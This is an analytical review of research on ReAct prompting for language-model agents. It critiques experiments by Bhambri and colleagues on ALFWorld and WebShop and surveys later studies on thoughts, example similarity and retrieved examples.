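These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often commands were invalid when they didn't follow a thought. A stuck agent may write more thoughts and issue more invalid commands without either causing the other. Haiku is also a poor test because, according to the same paper, it couldn't word commands correctly in any game, which probably explains its 90%.

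An invalid command can also follow sensibly from a thought. If an agent writes that it should put the pencil on the shelf and then types "put pencil on shelf", it has followed its plan, but the game rejects the command because it requires numbered objects and the wording "in/on". To find out whether agents act on their thoughts, one would have to check whether the command matches the plan, not only whether the game accepts it.

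Bhambri and colleagues read some of the thoughts and found that they typically listed every possible location as a place to visit next. An agent could follow such a list faithfully and still get no help in choosing where to go.

### Scores near zero in WebShop

In the shopping experiment, GPT-4 and Claude each received 50 instructions, and the other models received 500. The table shows the percentage of successful purchases. Bhambri and colleagues didn't test the reversed order here.

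| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 1.12 | 7.24 | 8 | 4.64 | 4 | 1.44 |
| ReAct | 1.04 | 7.16 | 4 | 2.24 | 4 | 3.16 |
| Opening plan | 2.20 | 7.52 | 8 | 4.68 | 4 | 3.28 |
| Anonymised plan | 1.88 | 6.12 | 8 | 4.52 | 2 | 3.92 |
| Placebo | 1.52 | 7.40 | 6 | 4.08 | 4 | 2.04 |
| Failures | 3.48 | 7.20 | 8 | 4.68 | 2 | 1.20 |
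| Explained failures | 3.48 | 7.24 | 8 | 4.68 | 4 | 2.16 |

Bhambri and colleagues point out that the edited prompts did about as well as ReAct or better, as they did in ALFWorld. But removing thoughts can hardly lower success rates that are already close to zero. GPT-4's scores range from two to four successful purchases, and Claude's from one to two.

The scores also vary a lot when the prompt stays the same. When Bhambri and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 500 instructions a second time, its success rate was 9% instead of 4.68% with the opening plan, and 4% instead of 2.24% with ReAct. These differences are as large as most of the differences between prompts.

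PaLM-540B had succeeded on 40% of instructions with ReAct, and Yao reported 35.8% for GPT-3. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that newer models did so much worse because the instructions no longer resembled the example. They didn't have the original 500 instructions, so they drew new ones at random from WebShop's collection of about 12,000, and they think this may have broken a link between example and query. They count the low scores as further support for the similarity explanation.

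This explanation is unconvincing because the original prompt used the deodorant example for every purchase, so the link was already weak. The explanation works only if the original instructions were much closer to the deodorant purchase than a random sample from the same collection would be, and Bhambri and colleagues don't show that they were. They also didn't measure how similar their own instructions were to the example or check whether the agents succeeded more often on the closer ones.

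A problem with the set-up seems more likely. GPT-4 is a far stronger model than the GPT-3 of 2022, yet it succeeded about a ninth as often with the ReAct prompt. The models may have worded their clicks and searches in a form the program couldn't read, as GPT-4o did in ALFWorld when it put explanations in front of its commands. Counting the runs that ended without a purchase would help test this, because an agent whose commands fail can't buy anything, while one that misunderstands the task should still buy something.

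## Changing the examples so that they match the task less

Bhambri and colleagues always matched the examples to the query's task type when they edited the thoughts. In the other half of their experiments, they kept the thoughts and made the examples less like the query. When both examples came from a different task type than the query, no model completed more than 6.6% of the household games.

The collapse occurred in every model, and chance can't explain it. But besides not showing the agent a similar solution, a mismatched example usually leaves out a command that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the prompt.

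### Six changes to the examples

Three of the six changes keep the task type the same. The synonyms prompt renames objects and furniture in the examples but not in the query or the game. For example, a cabinet becomes a cupboard and a microwave becomes an oven. The futile-steps prompt is meant to move the object's destination to one that no query shares, and to add steps that achieve nothing. In the printed apple example, however, the destination is still the side table, and the only visible change is that the agent goes back to five places it has already searched. The shortest-solutions prompt removes all searching, so the agent goes straight to the apple in the garbage can and finishes in 4 commands instead of 12.

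The other changes use examples from different task types. One prompt contains six examples, one of each type, with the matching one last. Another has an example of a different type followed by a matching example. In the last prompt, both examples come from a different type.

The table gives the percentage of games completed. It includes an older GPT-4 model, GPT-4-0314. As before, the GPT-4 models and Claude played 60 games each.

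| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only, both examples matching | 34.3 | 44 | not reported | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct, both examples matching | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Futile steps | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
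| All six types | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
| One mismatched | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Both mismatched | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

With both examples mismatched, Claude completed 4 games instead of 34, and GPT-4-0613 completed 2 instead of 16. The formula for the difference between two prompts gives a 95% interval of 36 to 64 points for Claude's drop and 11 to 35 points for GPT-4-0613's. The paper reports an interval of exactly 0% to 0% for the older GPT-4, because the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when every run fails, but 60 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

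### Most models needed only one matching example

When Bhambri and colleagues mismatched one of the two examples, GPT-3.5-Instruct completed 24 of 134 games instead of 68. Claude completed two more games, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score hardly changed. The two GPT-4 models each completed four fewer of their 60 games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They write that success falls significantly, but these results show that only for GPT-3.5-Instruct.

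The prompt with all six types had a similarly small effect. Only one of its six examples matches the query, yet Claude solved only four fewer games and GPT-4-0613 two fewer. The older GPT-4 scored the same as before, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly better.

In most of these models, success doesn't decline gradually as the examples become less suitable. Claude completed 34 games with two matching examples, 36 with one and 4 with none. If success depended on the examples' average similarity to the query, replacing one of the two should have noticeably reduced it. A single matching example seems to supply something the agent needs, which could be a whole solution to imitate or just the wording of a command.

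The position of the matching example may have helped, since it always came last, directly before the query. For the six-type prompt, the researchers had tried the matching example at the beginning, middle and end with GPT-3.5-Turbo and kept the position that worked best, but they didn't report how much worse the others were. They didn't run the prompt with one mismatched example in the opposite order, so these results may overstate how useful a single matching example would be elsewhere in the prompt.

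The results also don't support the claim that ReAct needs "instance-specific" examples, meaning examples written for the particular task. Even in the original prompts, the objects and rooms in the examples usually differ from those in the query. The prompts use the same worked example about a spray bottle and a toilet for every game in which the agent has to put one object somewhere. Most of the models needed an example of the right task type, and ALFWorld has only six types. But someone preparing an agent for a job with hundreds of task types would still face the burden that Bhambri and colleagues describe.

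### Shorter solutions doubled GPT-4's score

With the search removed from the examples, GPT-4-0613 completed 32 games instead of 16, and the older GPT-4 completed 30 instead of 14. The interval for GPT-4-0613's gain runs from 10 to 44 points. The other three models did worse by 7.5 to 13.3 points.

Bhambri and colleagues included this change because they thought the way the search goes in an example shouldn't matter to an agent that reasons. They count the lower scores as signs of imitation. That is plausible, since an agent that has only seen objects found on the first try may not know how to continue when one isn't. The printed apple example also loses its only "open" command, because the garbage can has no lid.

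GPT-4's improvement is harder to explain by similarity. Its agents still had to search their rooms, so the shortened examples resembled their task less than the original examples did. Perhaps the long searches in the original examples had led GPT-4 to check every location in order and run out of turns, but the paper doesn't include the transcripts that would show whether this happened.

The result also complicates the earlier finding that GPT-4 did badly when its examples contained thoughts. The shortened apple example has four thoughts for four commands, a higher proportion than in any of the prompts with edited thoughts, yet GPT-4-0613 completed 53.3% of its games. It completed 70% with full-length examples and no thoughts. Thoughts may therefore have hurt GPT-4 most when the examples also included a long search. An Act-only prompt with the shortest solutions would help check this.

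The futile steps had less effect. Claude completed six fewer games, which the paper describes as a severe impact, but the interval runs from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 8, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-Instruct's drop from 68 games to 57 could also be due to chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly better than before.

### The synonym prompt contains a broken command

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6% when the examples used synonyms, and GPT-4-0613 completed 6 games instead of 16. These drops are weaker evidence of literal copying than they would be if only the names had changed, because the printed prompt also changes the command "open" to "oballpointpen". The agent types "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and the game answers "You oballpointpen the refrigerator 1."

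The cause seems to be an automatic search-and-replace that also changed parts of words. Bhambri and colleagues mention 36 replacements but list only 35. The missing one was evidently "pen" to "ballpointpen", which also changed the word "open". Similarly, replacing "pot" with "saucepan" changed "potato" to "saucepanato".

A strange word for a potato probably does little harm, but an agent that copies "oballpointpen" can't open a fridge, a cabinet or a drawer, so it will never find an object inside one. If the agents read the prompt as printed, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the synonyms and how much from the broken command. Some replacements also aren't synonyms. A credit card became an "amexcard", and the kitchen in the apple example became a "livingroom".

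For the two models that did well, the error makes the result more impressive. Claude completed 30 games instead of 34, and GPT-3.5-Instruct scored 47.6% instead of 50.7%. (*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* reports a ReAct score of 44.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, slightly below its score with the synonyms.) These agents had to translate the names of the furniture back into the game's vocabulary. To complete any game with the object in a closed container, they also had to work out the command "open". An agent that only reproduced text from its examples couldn't have done either.

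### Commands missing from the mismatched examples

For the prompt in which both examples are mismatched, Bhambri and colleagues assigned each query type one other type, which they say they chose arbitrarily. The table lists these assignments alongside the commands in the examples that Yao published and that the ALFWorld code loads.

| Type of query | Type of both examples | Needed command that the examples don't show |
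|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine under a lamp | put an object in/on a place |
| Clean and put | Cool and put | clean an object with the sink basin |
| Heat and put | Put an object somewhere | heat an object with the microwave |
| Cool and put | Put two objects | cool an object with the fridge |
| Examine under a lamp | Clean and put | use the desk lamp |
| Put two objects | Heat and put | none |

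In five of the six types, the examples never show a command that the agent needs to finish the task. The count would be four if the prompts came from the older of the two files in Yao's repository. In that file, both examples of examining an object end with a "put" command, though the game's response to it is wrong ("You turn on the desklamp 1"). The paper doesn't specify which file the mismatched prompts came from, and some of its printed prompts match one file while others match the other.

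This problem remains even though task types share many actions. An agent that has to clean a lettuce can produce seven of the eight commands in the worked solution and still fail because it can't produce the cleaning command.

Some of the missing commands are easier to guess than others. An agent that has read "cool pan 1 with fridge 1" might well try "clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1". But if it has to heat an egg after reading two examples of putting things down, it has no similar command to adapt. In Yao's heating examples, the agent stands in front of a closed microwave holding the egg and types "heat egg 2 with microwave 1". A person who knew kitchens but not this game would more likely open the door and put the egg inside.

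If agents could never guess a missing command, they could complete only the games that involve placing two objects. These make up 17 of the 134 games, or 10 of the 60, so the highest possible score would be 12.7% or 16.7%. PaLM-540B completed only 7 of the 17 with its best matching examples. A model that did equally well on these games and failed all the others would score 5.2%, the same as GPT-3.5-Instruct with both examples mismatched. Missing commands could therefore produce a collapse of about the observed size even in an agent that reasoned well. This calculation doesn't show that they did, because agents can guess some of the commands.

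The pencil game from the paper's appendix shows how hard it is to tell. The agent was given two examples of examining objects under a lamp. It began with a correct thought about finding a pencil and putting it in a shelf. After finding the pencil, it wrote, "A shelf is more likely to appear in shelf (1-6)." The agent in the examples uses this sentence to start looking for a lamp, but it makes no sense for a shelf. After visiting several shelves, the agent wrote that it had found no place to put the pencil. Later it wrote that nobody in the household was available to help, and it failed the task.

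The agent understood the goal but imitated the wording of an unsuitable example. It may also have lacked the command for putting things down, but this is a guess because the appendix leaves out its commands. Since the agent with one matching example and the ordinary ReAct agent with two also failed this game in much the same way, something other than the mismatch was making it difficult.

### Two tests that seem to show every command

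Two smaller tests appear to avoid the problem of missing commands. In the first, the examples showed GPT-3.5-Instruct how to put one object somewhere, but the task was to place two. The agent only had to do the same thing twice, using commands it had seen, but Bhambri and colleagues report that its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the second, the examples showed how to heat an object and put it somewhere, but the task was only to put one somewhere. The agent could have followed the examples and skipped the heating, but its success rate fell from 18% to 0%.

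If these descriptions are accurate, the tests are the paper's best evidence that the agent doesn't reason from one chore to another, because missing commands can't explain the failures and the new tasks require very little adaptation.

The starting figures are odd, though. They imply that GPT-3.5-Instruct, with matching examples, completed 52% of the games with two objects but only 18% of the games with one. PaLM-540B did much better with one object than with two, at 65% on average against 24%.

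The percentages also don't fit the number of games. ALFWorld's usual test has 17 games that involve placing two objects, and no whole number of successes out of 17 rounds to 9%. It has 24 games that involve placing one object, and no whole number of successes out of 24 rounds to 18%. Of the six task types, only heating, with 23 games, can produce both 52% and 9% (12 and 2 successes), and only placing two objects can produce 18% (3 successes).

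The mapping assigns those query types to the same two sets of examples. Heating queries get the examples of putting one object somewhere, and queries about two objects get the heating examples. Most likely, both results come from the main experiment and the paper misdescribes the queries. But the descriptions could be right if the researchers used a different set of games or averaged several runs.

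If the queries were misdescribed, the tests show much less. The agents that fell from 52% to 9% would have had to heat something without having seen the command for it. The agents that fell from 18% to 0% would still have seen every command they needed, but their drop would amount to three games, which could easily be due to chance.

GPT-3.5-Instruct completed 7 of 134 games when both examples were mismatched. If none of those seven games involved two objects, they all came from task types where the examples lacked a needed command. That would complicate the missing-command objection, because the agent would have sometimes guessed a missing command, yet failed every game whose examples showed all the commands it needed.

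### An opening plan with mismatched examples

Bhambri and colleagues repeated some of these tests with the opening plan, but only on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Examples | Success with thoughts between actions (%) | Success with an opening plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both matching | 27.6 | 46.6 |
| All six types | 32 | 40.3 |
| One mismatched | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Both mismatched | 1.6 | 10.4 |

The researchers take the decline in the last column to confirm that agents fail to generalise. This decline is also more gradual than the same model's decline with thoughts between actions. A single mismatched example removed the whole advantage of the opening plan, perhaps because the two examples then contained different plans. With all six types in the prompt, the loss was only about six points.

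When both examples were mismatched, the agents with an opening plan still did better than those with thoughts between actions. The first group completed 14 of 134 games (about 10%), while the second scored 1.6%, which is consistent with 1 game out of 60. The interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points. The match between examples and query clearly mattered, but the arrangement of the thoughts also mattered, even when the examples matched poorly.

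The paper doesn't test an Act-only prompt with mismatched examples. In the notation used earlier, where T records whether the examples contain thoughts and M whether they match the query, the results give S(1, 1), S(0, 1) and S(1, 0), but not S(0, 0). For Claude, these are 56.6%, 43.3% and 6.6%. If Claude had scored 0% on mismatched examples without thoughts, then thoughts would have helped it slightly to adapt, but if it had scored 20%, they would have made it do worse.

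The two effects can still be compared separately without that fourth value. Claude's score fell 50 points when the examples matched the task less and 13 points when the thoughts were removed. GPT-4-0613's score fell 23 points with the less closely matched examples but rose 43 points without the thoughts. Because GPT-4-0613 started at 26.7%, its score couldn't fall by more than 26.7 points, so the comparison understates the effect of the mismatch.

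### Measuring similarity with embeddings

The experiments above treat the match mostly as a matter of task type. Bhambri and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to measure it by degrees. They used a small language model, MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn the 134 tasks and the original examples into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

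cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means that the texts are very similar according to the model. The researchers plotted these similarities against success for Claude, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Instruct. They reported much lower success when the examples and the query belonged to different types (the off-diagonal cases).

The similarity plot shows the same collapse as before. Examples of a different task type get a lower similarity score, but they also tend to lack a necessary command, so the plot can't separate the effect of low similarity from that of a missing command. An analysis within one task type would be more informative, because all the examples would show the necessary commands. One could then check whether an agent that has read about putting a spray bottle on a toilet does better with a soap bottle and a toilet than with a pencil and a shelf. The paper reports no such comparison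 and no correlation between similarity and success.

### Three ways in which similar examples could help

"Success depends on similarity" can mean at least three things, and they have different implications for whether the agent reasons.

The agent may copy a retrieved solution, as Bhambri and colleagues believe. This fits what Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati reported about chain-of-thought prompts for planning problems in *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024). Copying would explain why most models needed only one matching example, and why the agent with the pencil looked for a shelf as if it were a lamp. It wouldn't explain how Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct coped with renamed furniture and a broken command, or why GPT-4 did better with examples that didn't show it how to search.

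A matching example may instead teach the agent the commands, and the agent could then be working out the solution itself. This would also explain why one matching example was usually enough and why scores collapsed when the last one was removed, since in most task types that was when the necessary command disappeared. GPT-3.5-Instruct is the main exception. With one mismatched example, it lost 44 of its 68 successes even though its examples still included every command.

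The agent may also use the examples to infer what kind of task it faces. After two heating examples, it may conclude that it has to heat an object, even if the query only asks it to move one. An agent that gives more weight to the examples than to the instruction would then go wrong even if it knew all the commands. This would explain why GPT-3.5-Instruct had trouble with a mixed pair of examples, even though the matching one came directly before the query. The pencil run is evidence against this explanation, because that agent stated its goal correctly after reading two examples of a different task, but it is only one run of an unnamed model.

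Adding a list of valid commands to the prompt with two mismatched examples would test whether the agents failed only because they lacked the commands. If so, most of their success should return. If it didn't, the researchers could add a sentence warning that the new task is of a different kind from the examples. That should help an agent that has misjudged the task, but not one that can only copy a solution.

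## Raising success by choosing better examples

If agents fail because their examples don't match the task, closer examples should help them succeed. Several studies from 2025 tested this on newer models by storing completed runs and having a program pick the most similar ones as examples for each new task. In ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 73% to 89%. The new examples were closer to the task, but they also came from a different source, and they all contained thoughts.

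### An agent that collects its own examples

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) started with a store of 18 human-written runs, three for each of ALFWorld's six task types. GPT-4o-mini then attempted a series of training tasks. Whenever it completed one, the program added the run, including the agent's opening plan and thoughts, to the store so that it could serve as an example in later tasks. The program discarded failed runs.

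The program retrieves examples at every decision, not once per task. It compares the agent's goal g, plan p and current thought r with those in the stored runs, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The score of step i in stored run j is the average of the three comparisons:

s(j, i) = ⅓ [cos(g, gⱼ) + cos(p, pⱼ) + cos(r, rⱼᵢ)]

Similarity in this method depends partly on whether two agents wrote similar thoughts, so an Act-only agent, which writes none, couldn't use the method unchanged.

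| Model and store | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 18 human-written runs | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after 100 training tasks | 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after 3,500 training tasks | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, curated store | 93 |
| GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini | 88 |

Collecting runs raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 16 percentage points, about as much as the 15 points gained by replacing it with GPT-4o. The one-point difference is little more than one game in ALFWorld's usual test. The paper's text gives a gain of 20 points, but that figure matches only the result for the curated store.

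To curate the store, Sarukkai and colleagues maintained several stores in parallel and copied the more successful ones. They also kept individual runs that had tended to help the agent succeed when it read them. Curation selects runs by their results, so the four points it added probably came more from the quality of the examples than from their similarity to the task.

Eleven of the 16 points of improvement came in the first 100 training tasks. The agent with human-written runs read six examples at a time, but its store held only three of each task type, so at least three of the six came from other types. After 100 tasks, the store probably had enough runs of most types to fill all six places. The next 3,400 tasks could then supply only closer matches within a type, and they added five points. This may suggest that matching the task type matters more than matching the object or room, although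 the agent's own runs were also replacing human-written ones during the first 100 tasks, which may have helped for a different reason.

### Similarity, source and number of examples

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) separated these factors better in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-4o on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and music. The agent attempted 168 tasks, with at most one example in each prompt.

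| Example in the prompt | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks completed in repeated runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 |
| The same human-written run every time | 50.6 | 40.5 |
| An agent's run, chosen at random | 58.9 | 43.5 |
| The most similar agent's run, by word-level comparison | 61.0 | 52.4 |
| The most similar agent's run, by cosine similarity | 64.0 | 57.1 |

Using a randomly chosen agent run as the example raised success by 24 points, and choosing the most similar run added another two to five. Choosing by similarity improved reliability more, by 9 to 14 points. Adding a second example made little difference. Success stayed at 58.9% with random runs and went from 64.0% to 63.7% with runs chosen by cosine similarity.

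These results are far from the collapse that Bhambri and colleagues saw with mismatched examples in ALFWorld. One likely reason is that agents in AppWorld can use a documentation app to look up commands they need when an unsuitable example doesn't show them. Gupta and colleagues also found that examples helped on a harder set of tasks involving apps that appear in none of the stored runs.

In *Inference-Time Distillation*, a follow-up to the ALFWorld study, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) stored 500 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them as examples for cheaper models. Their prompt always lists the available actions, so removing the examples doesn't remove the commands. Without examples, GPT-4.1-mini completed 18% of the ALFWorld games, Llama 3.3 70B completed 50%, and Claude completed 89%. With retrieved examples, the two cheaper models each reached 87% and Claude reached 94%.

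Missing commands therefore can't be the whole reason GPT-4.1-mini needed examples. But Claude did well with little more than the list of commands. Whether examples are essential seems to depend heavily on the model, and they helped the strongest one much less. None of these agents read mismatched examples, though, so the results don't show whether a list of commands would have kept the agents in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment from failing.

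The follow-up also varied the number of examples and the size of the store separately. GPT-4.1-mini completed 75% of games with one retrieved example, 81% with two and 86% with four, and adding more made little difference. When the store grew from 100 runs to 500, success rose from about 84% to 87%, a gain of only about four games. Since the examples all came from Claude and the agent read the same number each time, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of similarity in ALFWorld.

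Sarukkai and colleagues examined 53 AppWorld tasks that GPT-4.1-mini failed and Claude completed. They asked another language model to find the cause, and it attributed 33 of the failures to examples that didn't show something the agent needed to do. In one case, the agent had to remove songs from a queue, but its examples showed only how to retrieve the queue. This fits the idea that agents learn from examples which operations to use. However, the evidence is weak because the researchers' question to the judging model suggested that the examples might have failed to teach something. They also didn't check how often successful agents had the same gaps in their examples.

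### When a similar example makes things worse

A close match can also mislead an agent if the example contains a mistake. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved earlier cases. One of them, which planned routes for a self-driving car, succeeded 40.5% of the time with a fixed store of 180 correct cases. Its success rate fell to 32.5% when it stored every case it handled, including its errors, but rose to 50.9% when it stored only cases that passed a check against the correct answer.

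As the stores grew, the retrieved examples became more similar to the query, and the agent's outputs became more similar to the outputs in those examples. Similar tasks often have similar solutions, so this alone doesn't prove copying. But the agent with the unfiltered store had closer examples than the agent with the fixed store and did worse, which is hard to explain unless it was reproducing the errors in those examples. Xiong and colleagues thus provide good evidence that similarity increases an example's influence, whether helpful or harmful.

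Examples that are equally similar to the task can also differ in effect. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that has to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. The agent initially gave a "go to" command a probability of 0.835. The researchers then showed it one of two stored records, both from this state and with the same available actions. One record's hint presented going to the desk as the next action, and the agent became more likely to do so. The other hint treated that step as already done, and the agent switched to "look". A similarity measure based only on the situation couldn't have told these records apart.

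### DICE: selecting examples for the next step

In *DICE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the useful parts of an example from the parts that are merely specific to it. A cleaning example might show that one washes things at a sink, which is useful in any cleaning task, and that the lettuce was in the fridge, which isn't. They call the useful part transferable knowledge (K) and the rest noise (ε), and argue that examples mislead an agent when the noise influences its next action (Aₜ).

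They present this as a causal graph in which K affects both the example D and the correct action, while ε affects only D. This makes D a collider, a variable with two causes. Once D is known, K and ε become statistically related, so ε can seem informative about the action without causing it. A simpler explanation is that the model reads the example, so anything in it may affect what the model does next. The graph as described has no direct arrow from the example to the action.

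At each step, the ideal version of DICE picks the example d with the lowest value of

J(d) = I(d; K_d) − β I(K_d; Aₜ)

Here, I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises irrelevant detail, and the second rewards knowledge that helps predict the next action.

Neither term can be computed directly. Wang and colleagues therefore use a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to extract the transferable knowledge from each example and from the agent's current situation. They treat the first term as constant and, because the next action isn't known yet, substitute the knowledge extracted from the current situation for it. The rule then picks the example whose extracted knowledge is closest to the current situation's by cosine similarity. They also prove that the ideal rule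 gives a tighter limit on how badly performance can drop on new tasks. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee better performance, and the proof doesn't cover the approximations.

The table shows success with GPT-3.5-Turbo. HotpotQA consists of trivia questions that require several searches. The stored runs came from the agents' own successes.

| How the program chose the examples | ALFWorld (%) | HotpotQA (%) | WebShop (%) |
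|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ReAct examples | 57.5 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, once per task | 58.2 | 34.7 | 30.5 |
| DICE, once per task | 61.2 | 36.3 | 31.3 |
| DICE, at every step | 67.9 | 41.4 | 35.0 |

In ALFWorld, ReAct completed 77 games with its fixed examples and 78 with examples chosen for having the most similar task wording. The fixed examples already match the task type, so this is another sign that a closer match within a type adds little. Using DICE to choose examples at every step raised the total to 91 games, a gain of 10 percentage points over the fixed examples. The 95% interval for that gain runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 22, treating the games as separate samples. The trivia result is firmer, with an interval of about 3 to 15 points if all 500 questions counted.

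On HotpotQA, the agent also did as well with three examples chosen by DICE as with six random ones. It answered questions correctly more often when their examples had higher relevance scores, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the score identifies useful examples. But the store contained only successful runs, so a question that closely resembled one of them was probably easier even without the examples.

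It isn't clear that choosing new examples at every step is what helps. In the follow-up by Sarukkai and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini scored 87% in ALFWorld whether or not it retrieved new examples at every step, and doing so only made the runs cheaper. The DICE agent may have benefited from reading a greater variety of examples during a task, which GPT-4.1-mini may not have needed because it already had six at once.

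In the DICE baselines, GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 57.5% of household games with ordinary ReAct prompts, close to the 59% in Cvijanović's short reproduction and about twice what Bhambri and colleagues found. It succeeded on 28% of WebShop instructions, compared with their 1%. Different versions of the model might explain some of these differences, but the WebShop gap strengthens the suspicion that a problem with Bhambri and colleagues' set-up caused their near-zero shopping scores.

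### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic tested whether an agent does better when it has a place to write thoughts, and whether examples of how to think help further. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool named "think". Willison (2025) pointed out in *The "think" tool* that the tool only records what the model writes. It is therefore much like a ReAct thought, except that the model calls it like its other tools.

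Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers while following a company's rules. The score is the proportion of tasks completed. In the airline tasks, Claude scored 0.370 without the tool and 0.570 with the tool and a prompt containing examples of suitable reasoning. The post's results table gives slightly different figures, 0.332 and 0.584. In the table, Claude scored 0.404 with the tool alone, so the tool raised the score by 7 percentage points and adding the prompt raised it by another 18. In the easier retail tasks, Claude scored 0.783 without the tool and 0.812 with the tool alone.

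This suggests that having somewhere to think helps a little and that guidance on what to think helps more. But the prompt also contained instructions, such as to list the rules that apply to the request. Anthropic didn't test the prompt without the tool, so the instructions might have helped even if Claude had written no thoughts.

Another experiment compares examples with instructions. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports that an agent using the open model Qwen3-32B did much worse on four benchmarks when its prompt no longer included examples of how to break down a problem. For this model, describing the principles behind the examples did not make up for removing them, and it lowered one of the two scores, F1, even further.

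In a note at the top of the post, Anthropic now recommends extended thinking in most cases. This built-in feature lets Claude reason before it responds. Extended thinking scored 0.412 in the original airline test, about the same as the tool alone, but Anthropic says the feature has since improved. The post's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much newer Claude models gain from the tool.

### The retrieved runs also contain thoughts

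Agents on newer models still benefit from good examples, but the retrieval experiments don't show that thoughts are unnecessary. Sarukkai, Gupta, Wang and their colleagues all worked with ReAct agents, and the runs they retrieved included thoughts. In the earlier notation, they varied the match M and kept T at 1. A run that matches the task more closely gives the agent a more suitable sequence of commands and more suitable thoughts to imitate, and either could account for the gain.

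The obvious control would be to retrieve the same runs and delete their thoughts. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) comes close, although its agents were trained on the runs instead of reading them in a prompt. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, agents succeeded 41.5% of the time after training on runs with full thoughts and 33.6% after training on runs with none. Truncated thoughts gave worse results than no thoughts, with success falling to 31.0% when each block was cut off at 500 characters and to 26.8% at 250.

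Deleting thoughts also shortens the examples and changes what the agent learns to write. *ReflAct* (2025) provides a more precise test by keeping the example tasks the same and changing only the content of the thoughts.

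## Keeping the example tasks and rewriting the thoughts

In *ReflAct*, Jeonghye Kim, Sojeong Rhee and colleagues compared three prompts that showed the same worked task, with the same commands and results, but varied the thoughts. GPT-4o completed 76.1% of the ALFWorld games without thoughts, 85.1% with ReAct's usual thoughts about the next action, and 93.3% with thoughts that relate the agent's situation to its goal. These gains can't be explained by an example that more closely resembles the games being tested.

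### Two ways to word a thought

Kim and colleagues think ReAct agents often fail because their thoughts are mostly about the next action. An agent may lose track of where it is or what it is holding, or choose an action that looks sensible but doesn't serve the goal. Their alternative prompt, ReflAct, has the agent describe its current state in relation to the goal before each action.

In the ALFWorld example task, the agent must put a spray bottle on a toilet. When it finds the bottle in a cabinet, the ReAct version has the thought "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." The ReflAct version has "Currently, I am at cabinet 2 and have found a spraybottle 2", followed by a remark that this brings the agent closer to its goal. The agent then takes the bottle in both versions, but only the ReAct thought includes that step.

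GPT-4o-mini wrote the new thoughts. The opening thought, which outlines the task and lists likely places to look, stayed the same word for word, so both kinds of agent read the same plan at the start of the example.

The prompts also differ in their instructions and in the number of thoughts in their examples. The ReAct instruction is to think about the current condition and plan future actions, while the ReflAct instruction is to reflect on the agent's state in relation to the goal. The printed ReAct example has three thoughts for six commands, and the ReflAct example has six. The ReAct prompt is therefore slightly inconsistent, because its instruction calls for a thought before every command but the agent in its example often skips it. ReflAct's advantage could come from the content of its thoughts, from their number, or from the consistency between its instruction and its example.

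In one respect, this test was more favorable to thoughts than the earlier experiments were. Yao and colleagues' program counted each thought as a turn, and Bhambri and colleagues kept that rule. In the newer set-up, the model writes its thought and its command in a single reply, so thinking doesn't use up moves.

### Success with each kind of thought

The table shows the percentage of the 134 ALFWorld games that each agent completed. For the opening-plan prompt, Kim and colleagues kept only the first thought in the example and asked the model to plan on its first turn.

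| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Opening plan | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

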